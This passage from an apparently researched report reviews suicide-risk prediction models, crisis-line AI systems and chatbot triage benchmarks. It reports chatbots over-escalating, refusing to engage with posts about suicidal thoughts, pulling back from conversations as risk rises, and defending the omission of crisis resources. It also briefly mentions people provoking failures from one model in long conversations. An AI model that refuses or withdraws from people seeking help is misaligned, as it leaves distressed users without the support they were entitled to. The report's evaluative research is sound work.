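*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021) reported that patients in the top 0.1% of risk predicted by the REACH VET model died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VA patients overall. Even at that rate, such a small group accounts for only 3% of the deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (2025) later found that the model missed 98.1% of suicides and had a positive predictive value of 0.05%, or one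 death for every 2,000 flags.

These figures are poor partly because the VA chose a very small group for individual attention. The list still gave clinicians new information. According to slides from the Veterans Health Administration, only 30% of the patients in the top 0.1% had already been identified as high-risk from clinical signs.

REACH VET 2.0 replaced the original algorithm in June 2025. It combines several models and uses predictors that change over time. ORNL reports that it identifies more cases, concentrates risk further and performs equitably across demographic groups, but gives no accuracy figures. If the VA keeps flagging 0.1% of patients, even a model that doubled the concentration of risk would flag only about 6% of the patients who die by suicide. Accuracy figures also don't measure whether being on the list helps a patient.

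### Pooled accuracy across 53 studies

The newest meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, covers 53 studies published up to April 2025, with 35 million records. It counted self-harm only if a hospital treated it. The table gives its pooled results.

| Outcome | Study design | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
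| Suicide | Cohort | 45% | 95% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 46% | 95% | 17% | 0.80 |
| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 46% | 93% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 82% | 91% | 16% | 0.93 |

The last row looks much better because of how researchers chose the participants. A cohort study takes a whole group of patients and checks what happened to them. A case-control study starts with people known to have harmed themselves and compares them with people who haven't, who are often much healthier. Triage staff see everyone who comes to them, so the cohort rows are the relevant ones.

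The specificity of about 95% is weak evidence that the models predict well. Where a study offered several cut-offs, the reviewers classed the top 5% as high risk. When an outcome is rare, even a bad model that flags 5% of people leaves about 95% of those without the outcome unflagged. Sensitivity is more informative. A random 5% of patients would include about 5% of those who later harm themselves, while the models' high-risk groups included about 46%.

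The PPVs assume annual base rates of 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm, so they would be lower over the shorter periods that matter for triage. Among patients leaving psychiatric hospital, a model slightly better than the pooled ones would have a PPV of 41% for self-harm within a year, but about 18% within four weeks.

The review concludes that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. It judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so even these figures may be too favourable. Its lead author, Spittal, had also worked on the Woodford meta-analysis, which reached much the same conclusion about clinicians' ratings.

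On the pooled figures, the models seem to meet a human-parity standard, but they and the clinicians were assessed on different mixes of patients. Clinicians in the Woodford meta-analysis had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 85%, both lower than the models'. Those clinicians were mostly rating emergency patients, while 24 of the 53 model studies used the general population or general patients. Only six model studies concerned people who had come to hospital for self-harm or had a history of it.

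### Why models do worse among people in crisis

Ranking patients by suicide risk is hard for both models and clinicians when all the patients are in crisis. In a hypothetical health system with 100,000 patients, 5,000 are in psychiatric care. Over the next month, 100 of those 5,000 attempt suicide, as do 50 of the other 95,000. A crude model that flags every psychiatric patient and nobody else would find two-thirds of the attempts with 95% specificity, for an AUC of 0.81. On a psychiatric ward, the same model would flag everyone, so its AUC would be 0.5.

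Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested a model on live records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They had developed it on the records of 3,250 people with confirmed suicide attempts and 12,695 with no history of one, and its AUC on those records was 0.90. From June 2019 to April 2020, it scored 77,973 adults as they arrived for hospital, emergency or day-surgery visits. It triggered no alerts, so its scores did not prompt anyone to give different care.

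The model's AUC for predicting suicide attempts within 30 days was 0.80 across the medical center, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54 in psychiatric care, which is hardly better than guessing. It predicted later visits for suicidal thoughts somewhat better, but its AUC still fell from 0.84 across the center to 0.63 in psychiatric care.

The psychiatric figure is imprecise because only 85 people in the whole study had a recorded attempt. Walsh and colleagues give a range of 0.539 to 0.548, but that range reflects only how the result changed when they varied the minimum length of a medical record. Chance could have moved the figure much further.

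In the same study, where staff screened every patient for suicide risk, the tenth of visits with the highest scores accounted for 7 of 45 attempts, not many more than a random tenth would. In other settings, the top tenth accounted for 29 of 58. At Vanderbilt, staff screened every patient in the emergency department and the psychiatric hospital, where the AUC was also low.

Walsh and colleagues offer two further explanations. Few attempts occurred in the psychiatric settings, and treatment there may have prevented some that the model predicted. They suggest building separate models for different settings. VA researchers tried something similar for veterans involved with the criminal courts or prisons, a high-risk group, but the gains were small. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (2025) reports about five more correctly flagged patients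 a month out of 672, and no improvement in predicting deaths.

The loss of accuracy varies between models. The Bentley study's model still had an AUC of 0.76 in emergency departments, perhaps because it used answers that clinicians had just obtained. Two health-record models in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* differed widely between settings. At 95% specificity, one detected 69% of later self-harm among all patients of a hospital system, while the other detected 29% among psychiatric emergency patients.

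### Adding a screening questionnaire

Health records contain little about how a patient feels today, and asking patients directly could help fill that gap. In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022) combined the Vanderbilt model with the short form of the Columbia scale, in which nurses ask up to six questions about a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, intent and past behaviour. The study covered 120,398 visits, 205 of which were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days.

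The record model alone had an AUC of 0.73 and the questionnaire alone had 0.82. Together they reached about 0.88. The questionnaire predicted best over short periods, which matter most for triage. Its AUC was 0.84 over seven days and 0.77 over 180 days, while the record model's rose slightly as the period lengthened.

Combining the record model with the questionnaire looks much less useful at a practical cut-off. In the 5% of visits each method ranked as highest risk, the record model alone found 17% of the attempts, the questionnaire 73%, and the combinations between 70% and 76%. The AUC improved because the record model can rank patients who reported no recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour, as happened at about 95% of visits. The questionnaire cannot rank these patients because they all gave the same answers. However, the record model's ranking mostly affects people well below the cut-off.

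About 31% of the attempts followed a visit at which the patient had reported nothing. Flagging the top quarter of visits on the combined score would raise the share of attempts found from 69% to between 82% and 84%. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, each additional attempt found would require at least 800 extra flags. That might be acceptable if a flag meant one more question from a nurse. The Vanderbilt team has since tested prompts based on a risk model in a randomised trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025).

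### Predicting from a crisis call

A crisis line usually has only the conversation, without a health record. The Beijing hotline whose risk scale appeared in the previous section recorded its calls from 2015 to 2017 and followed callers for 12 months, so researchers can test AI models' predictions against what callers later did.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, built a system that works in four steps:

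1. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, transcribes the call. Calls lasted about an hour on average.
2. ChatGLM2-6B, a small language model that can run on the hospital's own computers, summarises the transcript in pieces of 2,000 Chinese characters. Each summary takes account of the piece before it and concentrates on the caller's current state, any stated intent and changes in mood.
3. GPT-4 receives the summaries, without identifying details, and rates the caller's risk. Its instructions include six example callers, three of whom later attempted or died by suicide.
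4. The system averages GPT-4's rating with the operator's score on the 16-point scale. If the operator gave 12 and GPT-4 gave 10, the result is 11 out of 16, or 69%, which counts as high risk.

Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 76% for the combination and 49% for the operator's scale alone, a gap of about 28 points. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into one number, which is high only if both are high:

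F1 = 2 × (PPV × sensitivity) ÷ (PPV + sensitivity).

The test set had 46 callers, 20 of whom later attempted or died by suicide. However, the percentages for the scale and the combination give whole numbers of people only if the comparison used 37 callers, 15 with a suicidal act and 22 without. The table shows the counts and what would happen if the hotline flagged everyone.

| Method | Correctly flagged, of 15 | Wrongly flagged, of 22 | F1 |
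|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's scale | 9 | 13 | 49% |
| GPT-4 and scale combined | 13 | 6 | 76% |
| Flagging everyone | 15 | 22 | 58% |

The 28-point gap comes from the combination making four more correct flags and seven fewer false ones than the scale. If the combination had missed one more of the 15, its F1 would have fallen from 76% to 73%. Two more misses and one more false flag would have lowered it to 67%. Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 90% for the combination and 29% to 67% for the scale. If the two scores were independent, the gap between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 53 points. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because both methods rated the same callers.

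The combination probably beat the scale on these callers, but the scale performed unusually badly on them. It scored lower than flagging every caller would have, and its specificity was 41%, compared with the 75% that Tong and colleagues estimated for all assessed callers. This may be partly because the hotline followed up a larger share of its high-risk callers, so people who scored high and never attempted suicide are over-represented.

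A larger study of the same hotline supports this reading. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from 1,549 callers and a model that analysed the sound of the call without a language model. The model's F1 score was 71%, only 2.4 points above the scale's. The two AI systems' scores were fairly close across the studies, while the scale scored 49% in the smaller study and about 69% in this one.

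GPT-4's results also depended heavily on its instructions. Without the six examples, it found 45% of the callers who later attempted or died by suicide, with a specificity of 96%. Adding the examples raised the share it found to 90% but reduced specificity to 62%. The examples lowered its cut-off for high risk more than they improved its ability to tell callers apart. Newer language models might do better, but some risk never comes up in the call. One caller, a 13-year-old girl, stated no intent or plan, and both the operator and GPT-4 rated her below high risk, which the follow-up showed was wrong.

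*Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, tested a new model, ACD-SSRNet, on 1,494 calls. In 746 of them, the caller later attempted or died by suicide. The model isolates the caller's voice and transcribes it, then looks for negative emotion in the sound and for distorted thinking in the words, such as seeing everything as all good or all bad. It links passages where these recur. The researchers split the calls into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four.

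ACD-SSRNet had a sensitivity of 82%, a PPV of 76% and an F1 of 79%, about 3 points above the best rival model. Chance is a much smaller problem here than with 37 callers. The result may still slightly overstate the model's performance, because the researchers chose some of its settings using the same F1 score they report as the outcome.

A bigger problem is that half of these callers went on to a suicidal act, compared with about 7% of all callers to the hotline. The published figures imply a specificity of about 75%, and the model's PPV would fall from 76% to about 20% at a base rate of 7%. The scale's PPV among all callers was 14.4%, with about the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 56%. ACD-SSRNet would be a clear improvement on the scale if its sensitivity and specificity held up among ordinary callers. But Song and colleagues did not compare it with the scale on the same calls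 or test it at another hotline, and they present it as support for counsellors, not as an autonomous triage system.

The recordings also come from calls in which a trained operator had built trust and asked about suicide. A model that scores them relies on that work, so its accuracy does not show how well it would conduct the conversation itself or rank texters in a queue from their first few messages.

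## How AI systems perform when clinicians' judgements are the answer key

The Beijing studies checked AI predictions against what callers later did. Most tests of language models instead use clinicians' judgements as the answer key. This makes testing much faster, because researchers can use invented cases and don't have to follow callers for a year. But such a test cannot show that a model judges risk better than clinicians do, and it marks the model correct when it repeats their mistakes.

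### The limit set by clinicians' ratings

The operator and GPT-4 both underrated the suicide risk of the 13-year-old caller in Beijing. If the operator's rating had been the answer key, GPT-4's would have been marked correct.

Using clinicians' judgements as the answer key can greatly distort a model's measured accuracy. Among 1,000 patients, 144 of whom harm themselves again, clinicians as accurate as those in the Woodford meta-analysis would flag about 173, including 45 of the 144. A model that flagged exactly the 144 would match only 45 of the clinicians' 173 high-risk patients, giving it an apparent sensitivity of 26%. A model that copied the clinicians would have an apparent sensitivity of 100% but miss 99 of the 144 patients who harm themselves again.

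Clinicians' judgements are a better answer key for risk recognition, which clinicians can check by reading the message. Taking the majority view of several clinicians cancels out some individual lapses, so a model may agree with the majority more often than a typical clinician does. That would be evidence that the model is consistent, but the majority view would still contain errors that clinicians share, such as the undue weight that VA clinicians may have given to protective factors.

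### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. Almost all the testing took place in March 2026. The study covers suicide risk along with other psychiatric emergencies, such as psychosis, delirium and eating disorders.

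Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk of suicide. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four cases, one at each level of urgency. A separate run of GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and one of the psychiatrists then checked all 112 and rejected none. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a message from the person concerned or from someone close to them. Each message contained every fact needed to judge the urgency and ended by asking whether the person needed medical help and how soon. The chatbot being tested received definitions of the four levels and had to choose one without asking questions.

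The main answer key was therefore the level that GPT-5.4 had aimed for and a psychiatrist had approved. The table pools the results for all 15 chatbots.

| Level | Care the person needs | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Self-care or an existing appointment | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Intermediate | Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Urgent | Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
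| Emergency | Immediate assessment | 94.5% | – | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-escalated (gave a less urgent response than the person needed) in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. Two of the 15 models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of these errors, and seven models made none. Because the errors cluster in a few models and cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 errors, so their reported confidence did not help identify them.

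Of the 786 errors, 763 (97.1%) were over-escalations, meaning the response was more urgent than the person needed. Accuracy averaged over the four levels ranged from 42.0% for GPT-4o to 71.8% for Grok-4. GPT-4o still recognised all 28 emergencies, though it got none of the 28 intermediate cases right. Grok-4 missed one of 26 emergencies. Across the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-escalate more.

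Much of the inaccuracy comes from where each chatbot sets the thresholds between urgency levels. All of them rank the cases roughly correctly by urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a fixed correction for each chatbot, such as counting its "urgent" as "intermediate", and applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before. A correction fitted to these 112 cases might not work on new ones, but the result suggests that a chatbot can score poorly on such a test without being poor at judging which cases are more urgent.

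Changing the answer key also changes the results. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, and in 62 cases at least three-quarters of the raters chose the same level. On those 62, the chatbots over-escalated 36.1% of the time by the original key and 23.1% by the clinicians' key. The rate fell because the clinicians often considered a case more urgent than its label. The share of emergencies missed was higher by the clinicians' key than by the original, at 8.1%.

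Six of the 28 emergency cases involved suicide risk, and the chatbots chose the emergency level in all 89 completed trials of those cases. All 23 errors were in the other emergency cases. Most involved people who could no longer look after themselves, and the chatbots often justified the lower level by saying that the person had no active suicidal intent. The 5.5% error rate for emergencies therefore doesn't show how often chatbots miss suicide risk, and six cases are too few to estimate that.

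The messages were also much easier to judge than most that a crisis line receives. Half were longer than 564 words, and they left out nothing important. Someone who texts a crisis line may begin with a few vague words, and the counsellor has to find out the rest.

### What chatbots do in a conversation

Choosing the right level on request is different from responding well to a person who has not asked for a rating. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, is supposed to direct users at high risk to 988. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, a month after the tool's launch, tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, the researchers used guidelines from 56 medical societies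 to set the right level of care for each case, then varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance in 16 ways.

The crisis messages appeared unpredictably. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Medical Brief, they were more common when the person described no specific method of suicide than when they described one. Crisis counsellors treat a specific plan as a sign of greater danger, so in this respect the messages followed the opposite pattern to human triage. Moen's (2026) review on an app maker's website, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, describes what appears to be the same test and reports that the crisis banner appeared in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

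ChatGPT Health also under-escalated about 52% of emergencies, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 5.5% above because these emergencies were mostly physical illnesses. The tests also differed in that Weilnhammer's team tested the underlying model, whereas a finished product adds its own instructions and safeguards.

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) scores whole conversations. One AI model plays a user with a set level of suicide risk and a more or less open way of talking about it, and the chatbot under test replies. A judge then rates the chatbot on whether it:

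- detected the risk
- asked directly about safety or suicidal thoughts
- guided the user to human help
- held a supportive conversation
- kept within the limits of an AI system.

The chatbot loses marks for missing risk and also, less heavily, for seeing risk where there is none.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested whether this scoring method is reliable, using 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Clinicians largely agreed with one another's ratings, and an AI judge largely agreed with the clinicians. The paper is evidence about the scoring method, not about how safe the three chatbots are. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, and the clinicians and researchers worked for the same company, Spring Health.

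Scale AI's *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its results, published in October 2026, cover 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most of them three messages long. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria for a good reply, weighted by importance. Another AI model drafted most of the lists, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. A panel of three AI judges decides which criteria the final reply meets.

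The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model did very well at avoiding harmful suggestions (94.5%) and fairly well at recognising distress (82.5%). It did worse at giving the right crisis resources (70.3%) and offering practical steps to calm the situation (46.0%). Scores hardly varied with the urgency of the case, ranging from 70.0% for people planning suicide or self-harm to 71.9% for people already acting on it.

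The most widely reported result concerns referral. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The underlying finding is narrower. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the resource criteria 35.3% of the time. A model could miss one by suggesting a therapist when the clinician had asked for a particular crisis service.

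Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations to see what the models had left out. The model had suggested some route to human help in 94.5%, leaving 5.5% with none, and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In 8%, it offered no route adequate to the risk. Such conversations made up 35.3% of those in which a model fully recognised the crisis, so about 2% of that larger group offered no route to human help and about 3% offered no adequate one. An AI model did most of this coding and a researcher checked a sample, so the percentages are approximate. Still, "incomplete referral in about a third" describes the result much better than "no referral in about a third".

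DistressBench is also a poor test of over-escalation. Every conversation involves someone in distress, so a model that recommended a crisis line to every user would lose few marks for it. That may be why its results seem to contradict those of the 15-chatbot study, where almost all the models' errors overstated the urgency. The prompts also differed, in that every message in the 15-chatbot study asked how soon the person needed help, while in DistressBench the chatbot usually had to raise the matter itself.

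Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a still larger set of simulations, published on 31 August 2026. The set included more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped to define the 14 behaviours that AI judges looked for. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

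Most of the remaining failures came when the user presented their request as a task, such as a piece of creative writing that was plausibly about their own suicide. Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occurred in the same reply, where the model urged the user to seek support and then did the task anyway. A test that checked only for a crisis number would pass such a reply.

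Longer and less explicit conversations seem to be harder for AI models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that when the company Mpathic tested six major models, they mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when signs of risk were subtle or emerged gradually. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, though the longer conversations may have been harder for reasons other than length. Rein's team also had people try to provoke failures from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and they succeeded in 18.

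### Why recognition can succeed when referral fails

Part of the gap comes from how DistressBench defines the two tasks. A reply can show recognition by acknowledging what the person has said. To pass the resources task, the final message must include each specific action the clinician listed. In 21% of the longer conversations Rein's team examined, the model had earlier suggested a route to help but left it out of the last reply. Most human readers would not call that a failure to refer, although a person whose situation has worsened may well need to hear the suggestion again.

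The models also seem to apply a different standard from the clinicians. Rein and colleagues paired each reply that had failed a criterion with a clinician-edited reply that met it. They asked the model that wrote the failed reply which of the two was better, without telling it which was its own. They then showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85.0% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consistently prefer it. For only 4.1%, the model could not tell the two apart.

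Misunderstanding the criteria therefore explains little of the shortfall. When the missing item was a resource, the models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their explanations. They may have been wrong, or the clinicians may have asked for more than some of these users needed, and the experiment cannot show which. Style also mattered, because models preferred the better-scoring reply 34.0% of the time when another model had written it, but only 10.4% of the time when a clinician had edited it. Even when researchers gave models their own account of the gap and asked for a new message, the result met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

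Safeguards separate from the model can fail even when the model has understood the message. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in up to 7.5% of attempts, which Rein's team attributes to a content filter. Replies were blank in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with an escalating, agitated user but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, returned blanks in 1.7% of attempts. ChatGPT Health's alerts had a similar fault, in that they were less likely to appear after the more specific and dangerous statement. Neither result is much evidence of whether the model itself could tell how serious the situation was.

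Crisis lines have written rules for acting on recognised risk, such as 988's compulsory safety assessment. In a general-purpose chatbot, the next step is mostly left to the model, which may respond to a request for help with a letter by only helping with the letter. If this lack of rules is a large part of the problem, fixed procedures may improve referral more than better recognition would. The DistressBench results are at least compatible with this, because some current models already do well on skills where models are generally weaker. The best model offered adequate calming steps 74.6% of the time, compared with a median of 46.0%.

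### How far clinicians agree with one another

Clinicians' judgements are a less reliable answer key when clinicians disagree with each other. In the 15-chatbot study, two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a clinician and a chatbot. The chatbots come close to human performance on this measure, but mainly because the clinicians disagreed so often. The clinicians agreed less about cases written as intermediate or urgent than about those at the extremes, and the chatbots also did worst on intermediate cases.

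Those clinicians may have been unusually inconsistent. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited them online and confirmed that they held medical licences, but recorded a specialty for only 12 of the 50. One of the 12 was a psychiatrist, and the others included general practitioners, anaesthetists and an orthopaedic surgeon. The clinicians spent an average of under two minutes on each case. Experienced crisis clinicians might agree more often.

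The table compares agreement across the three studies on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The studies used slightly different statistics, so small differences mean little. The AI judge in the last column is a model, or a panel of models, that grades other chatbots' replies.

| What the clinicians judged | Study | Agreement among clinicians | AI judge's agreement with their majority view |
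|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a person needs care | Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.50 | – |
| Whether a conversation was safe in five respects | Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Whether a reply met one written criterion | Rein and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| How safe a single reply was | Rein and colleagues | 0.03 | – |

Clinicians agreed more when the question was more tightly defined. The VERA-MH clinicians had trained together and filled in a 30-item form with a definition for each item. In DistressBench, clinicians gave the same verdict on 89.5% of the criteria about resources, where they only had to check whether the reply contained something specific. They agreed on 75.1% of the criteria about recognising distress, the lowest figure for any category, because the instructions did not specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it. When the same three clinicians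 rated how safe a reply was without detailed criteria, they agreed barely more than expected by chance.

Detailed criteria make clinicians' judgements more consistent, but don't make them correct. Rein and colleagues found that the criteria scores only weakly predicted whether the clinicians said they would send the reply (AUC 0.63). Long replies also score higher on the criteria, though a person in acute distress may not read them. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, more than twice as long as the median model's, and it dropped from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length.

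These benchmarks also lack a fair human comparison. The clinician-edited reference replies in DistressBench met 98.7% of the criteria, but their writers, unlike the models, could see the criteria. No counsellor answered the same messages under the same conditions, so we cannot tell whether the 88.4% is better or worse than human performance. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), released in September, had help from more than 80 licensed experts and covers far more than emergencies, but it too relies on expert judgement of what a good reply is.

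### Operators' ratings as labels on a helpline

Using real calls avoids the problem of invented cases, but the answer key is still a problem. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, used 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. The helpline's operators ask callers about suicidal thoughts with the Columbia scale and record each answer. The researchers classed a call as high-risk if the operator had recorded suicidal thoughts with a method, some intent to act, or a specific plan and intent.

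To protect callers, software at the helpline transcribed the recordings and removed names, so only the text left the building. The researchers trained language models on about 80% of the calls and tested them on the rest, using the Arabic text and an English translation. Llama-3.3-70B did best, finding 88.9% of the high-risk calls in the English translation. AceGPT-v2-70B, an Arabic-centred model, found 66.7% in the original Arabic.

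The test for high risk used only 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk, so 88.9% means 16 of 18. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 97%. The published scores imply six false flags among the other 42 calls, a specificity of about 86%. As in the 15-chatbot study, the models did worse on less severe cases, detecting a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts less well than a method, intent or plan.

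This tests whether the model can recognise an answer that is probably often in the text already. The operator asks the Columbia questions during the call, the caller answers, and the model then predicts what the operator wrote down from a transcript of that exchange. The Lebanese helpline is anonymous, so checking the model's predictions against later suicidal acts, as was done in Beijing, would be much harder.

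The operators' records were incomplete. Of the 438 clearly matched calls with at least one answer recorded, only 280 had all five answers, and 17 other calls had matched records that contradicted each other. A model like this might catch an operator's clerical error or fill in a missing answer. But if a caller hid a plan and the operator recorded none, a model that also found none would be marked correct.

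## The harms of escalating too little and too much, and where to set the threshold

Accuracy figures show how often a triage system errs, but not how much harm each error does. Under-escalation can leave someone alone during a suicide attempt. Over-escalation can bring police to the home of a caller who only wanted to talk, and that caller may say less next time. A service therefore has to set different risk thresholds for different responses, such as a follow-up call and a police dispatch.

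### Disclosure without an effective response

Sophie Rottenberg, who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, which she had used as a therapist named Harry.

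ChatGPT had recommended 988 to Rottenberg, though it is unclear whether she contacted the line. The referral could help only if she acted on it, and the people close to her never learned of the danger. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk.

Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The record can show what Rottenberg told ChatGPT and how it replied, but not what she would have done without it. She might have told a friend, or she might have told nobody, as is the case for roughly half or more of suicidal people.

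Many AI companies face lawsuits from the families of people who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, alleging that the chatbots led the person to suicide or supported them in it. A lawsuit can establish in detail how a product behaved in one case, and a pattern across cases can reveal a fault that the company should fix. But lawsuits leave out cases like Rottenberg's, whose parents chose not to sue, and everyone who confided in a chatbot and survived, so they cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

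ChatGPT has so many users that we should expect some suicides among people who confided in it, even if it had no effect on them or prevented many other deaths. OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR puts that at over 1.35 million people, assuming 900 million users. If those people died by suicide only at the general US rate of about 13 per 100,000 a year, about 175 of them would die within a year, and their real risk is surely higher.

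Human services have under-escalated too, in more obvious emergencies. Drapeau describes a study in which researchers listened to calls at 13 US crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. A suicide attempt was in progress in 33 of the calls. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of them. In eight, the caller changed their mind, and in ten, the counsellor started no rescue. These findings led the Lifeline to write its guidelines on imminent risk. In a 2012 study of eight Lifeline centres, emergency services went out in about 77% of calls with an attempt in progress. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one comes from forms counsellors filled in themselves, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the guidelines changed what counsellors did.

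### Chatbots that withdraw when risk appears

A chatbot can also fail a suicidal user by pulling back from the conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested this in July 2025 on OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. They wrote statements for five fictional clients, who each disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one at a time and in a different order. Then 43 US therapists and trainees reworded the statements, sent them to the model and rated its 829 replies.

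The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but it invited them to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. Invitations became rarer as the person disclosed more, and by the seventh message the model was 16% as likely to offer one as it had been at the first. Over the same messages it became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so the drop in invitations does not seem to come from a failure to recognize it.

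Such a reply can escalate too much and too little at once, because it points the person towards more urgent help while closing off the conversation they had chosen. Judd and colleagues argue that users may feel stigmatised or abandoned and stop seeking help. They also cite research showing that asking people about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They tested only one model and did not measure how its replies affected anyone in distress.

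Only some models seem to refuse outright. In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight models roughly 3,250 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21–28% of posts, Llama-3.1-8B with 10–19% and GPT-4o-mini with 3–7%. The other five, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, rarely refused.

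Goel's team then compared two ways of improving the replies. One was to tell the model what the post contained, for example that it expressed suicidal thoughts. This made refusals rarer, but on the Reddit posts, four of the eight models gave more replies with at least one fault, such as inattention, stigma or inaccurate information. On posts from X, the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant resources and advice to escalate when escalating wasn't appropriate.

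The other way was to give the model a protocol that clinicians had helped to write, with separate instructions for three levels of concern. Faulty replies became significantly rarer in 22 of 24 comparisons, and refusals fell among the models that had refused most often. With both the protocol and the label, only 1.9–3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, compared with 18–64% originally. The benefit to users may be smaller than these figures suggest, because an AI model, GPT-5-nano, scored the replies, and the scoring rubric probably overlaps heavily with the protocol. Still, the experiment separated recognising risk from knowing how to respond to it, and only the instructions reliably helped.

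### How often crisis lines send help without consent

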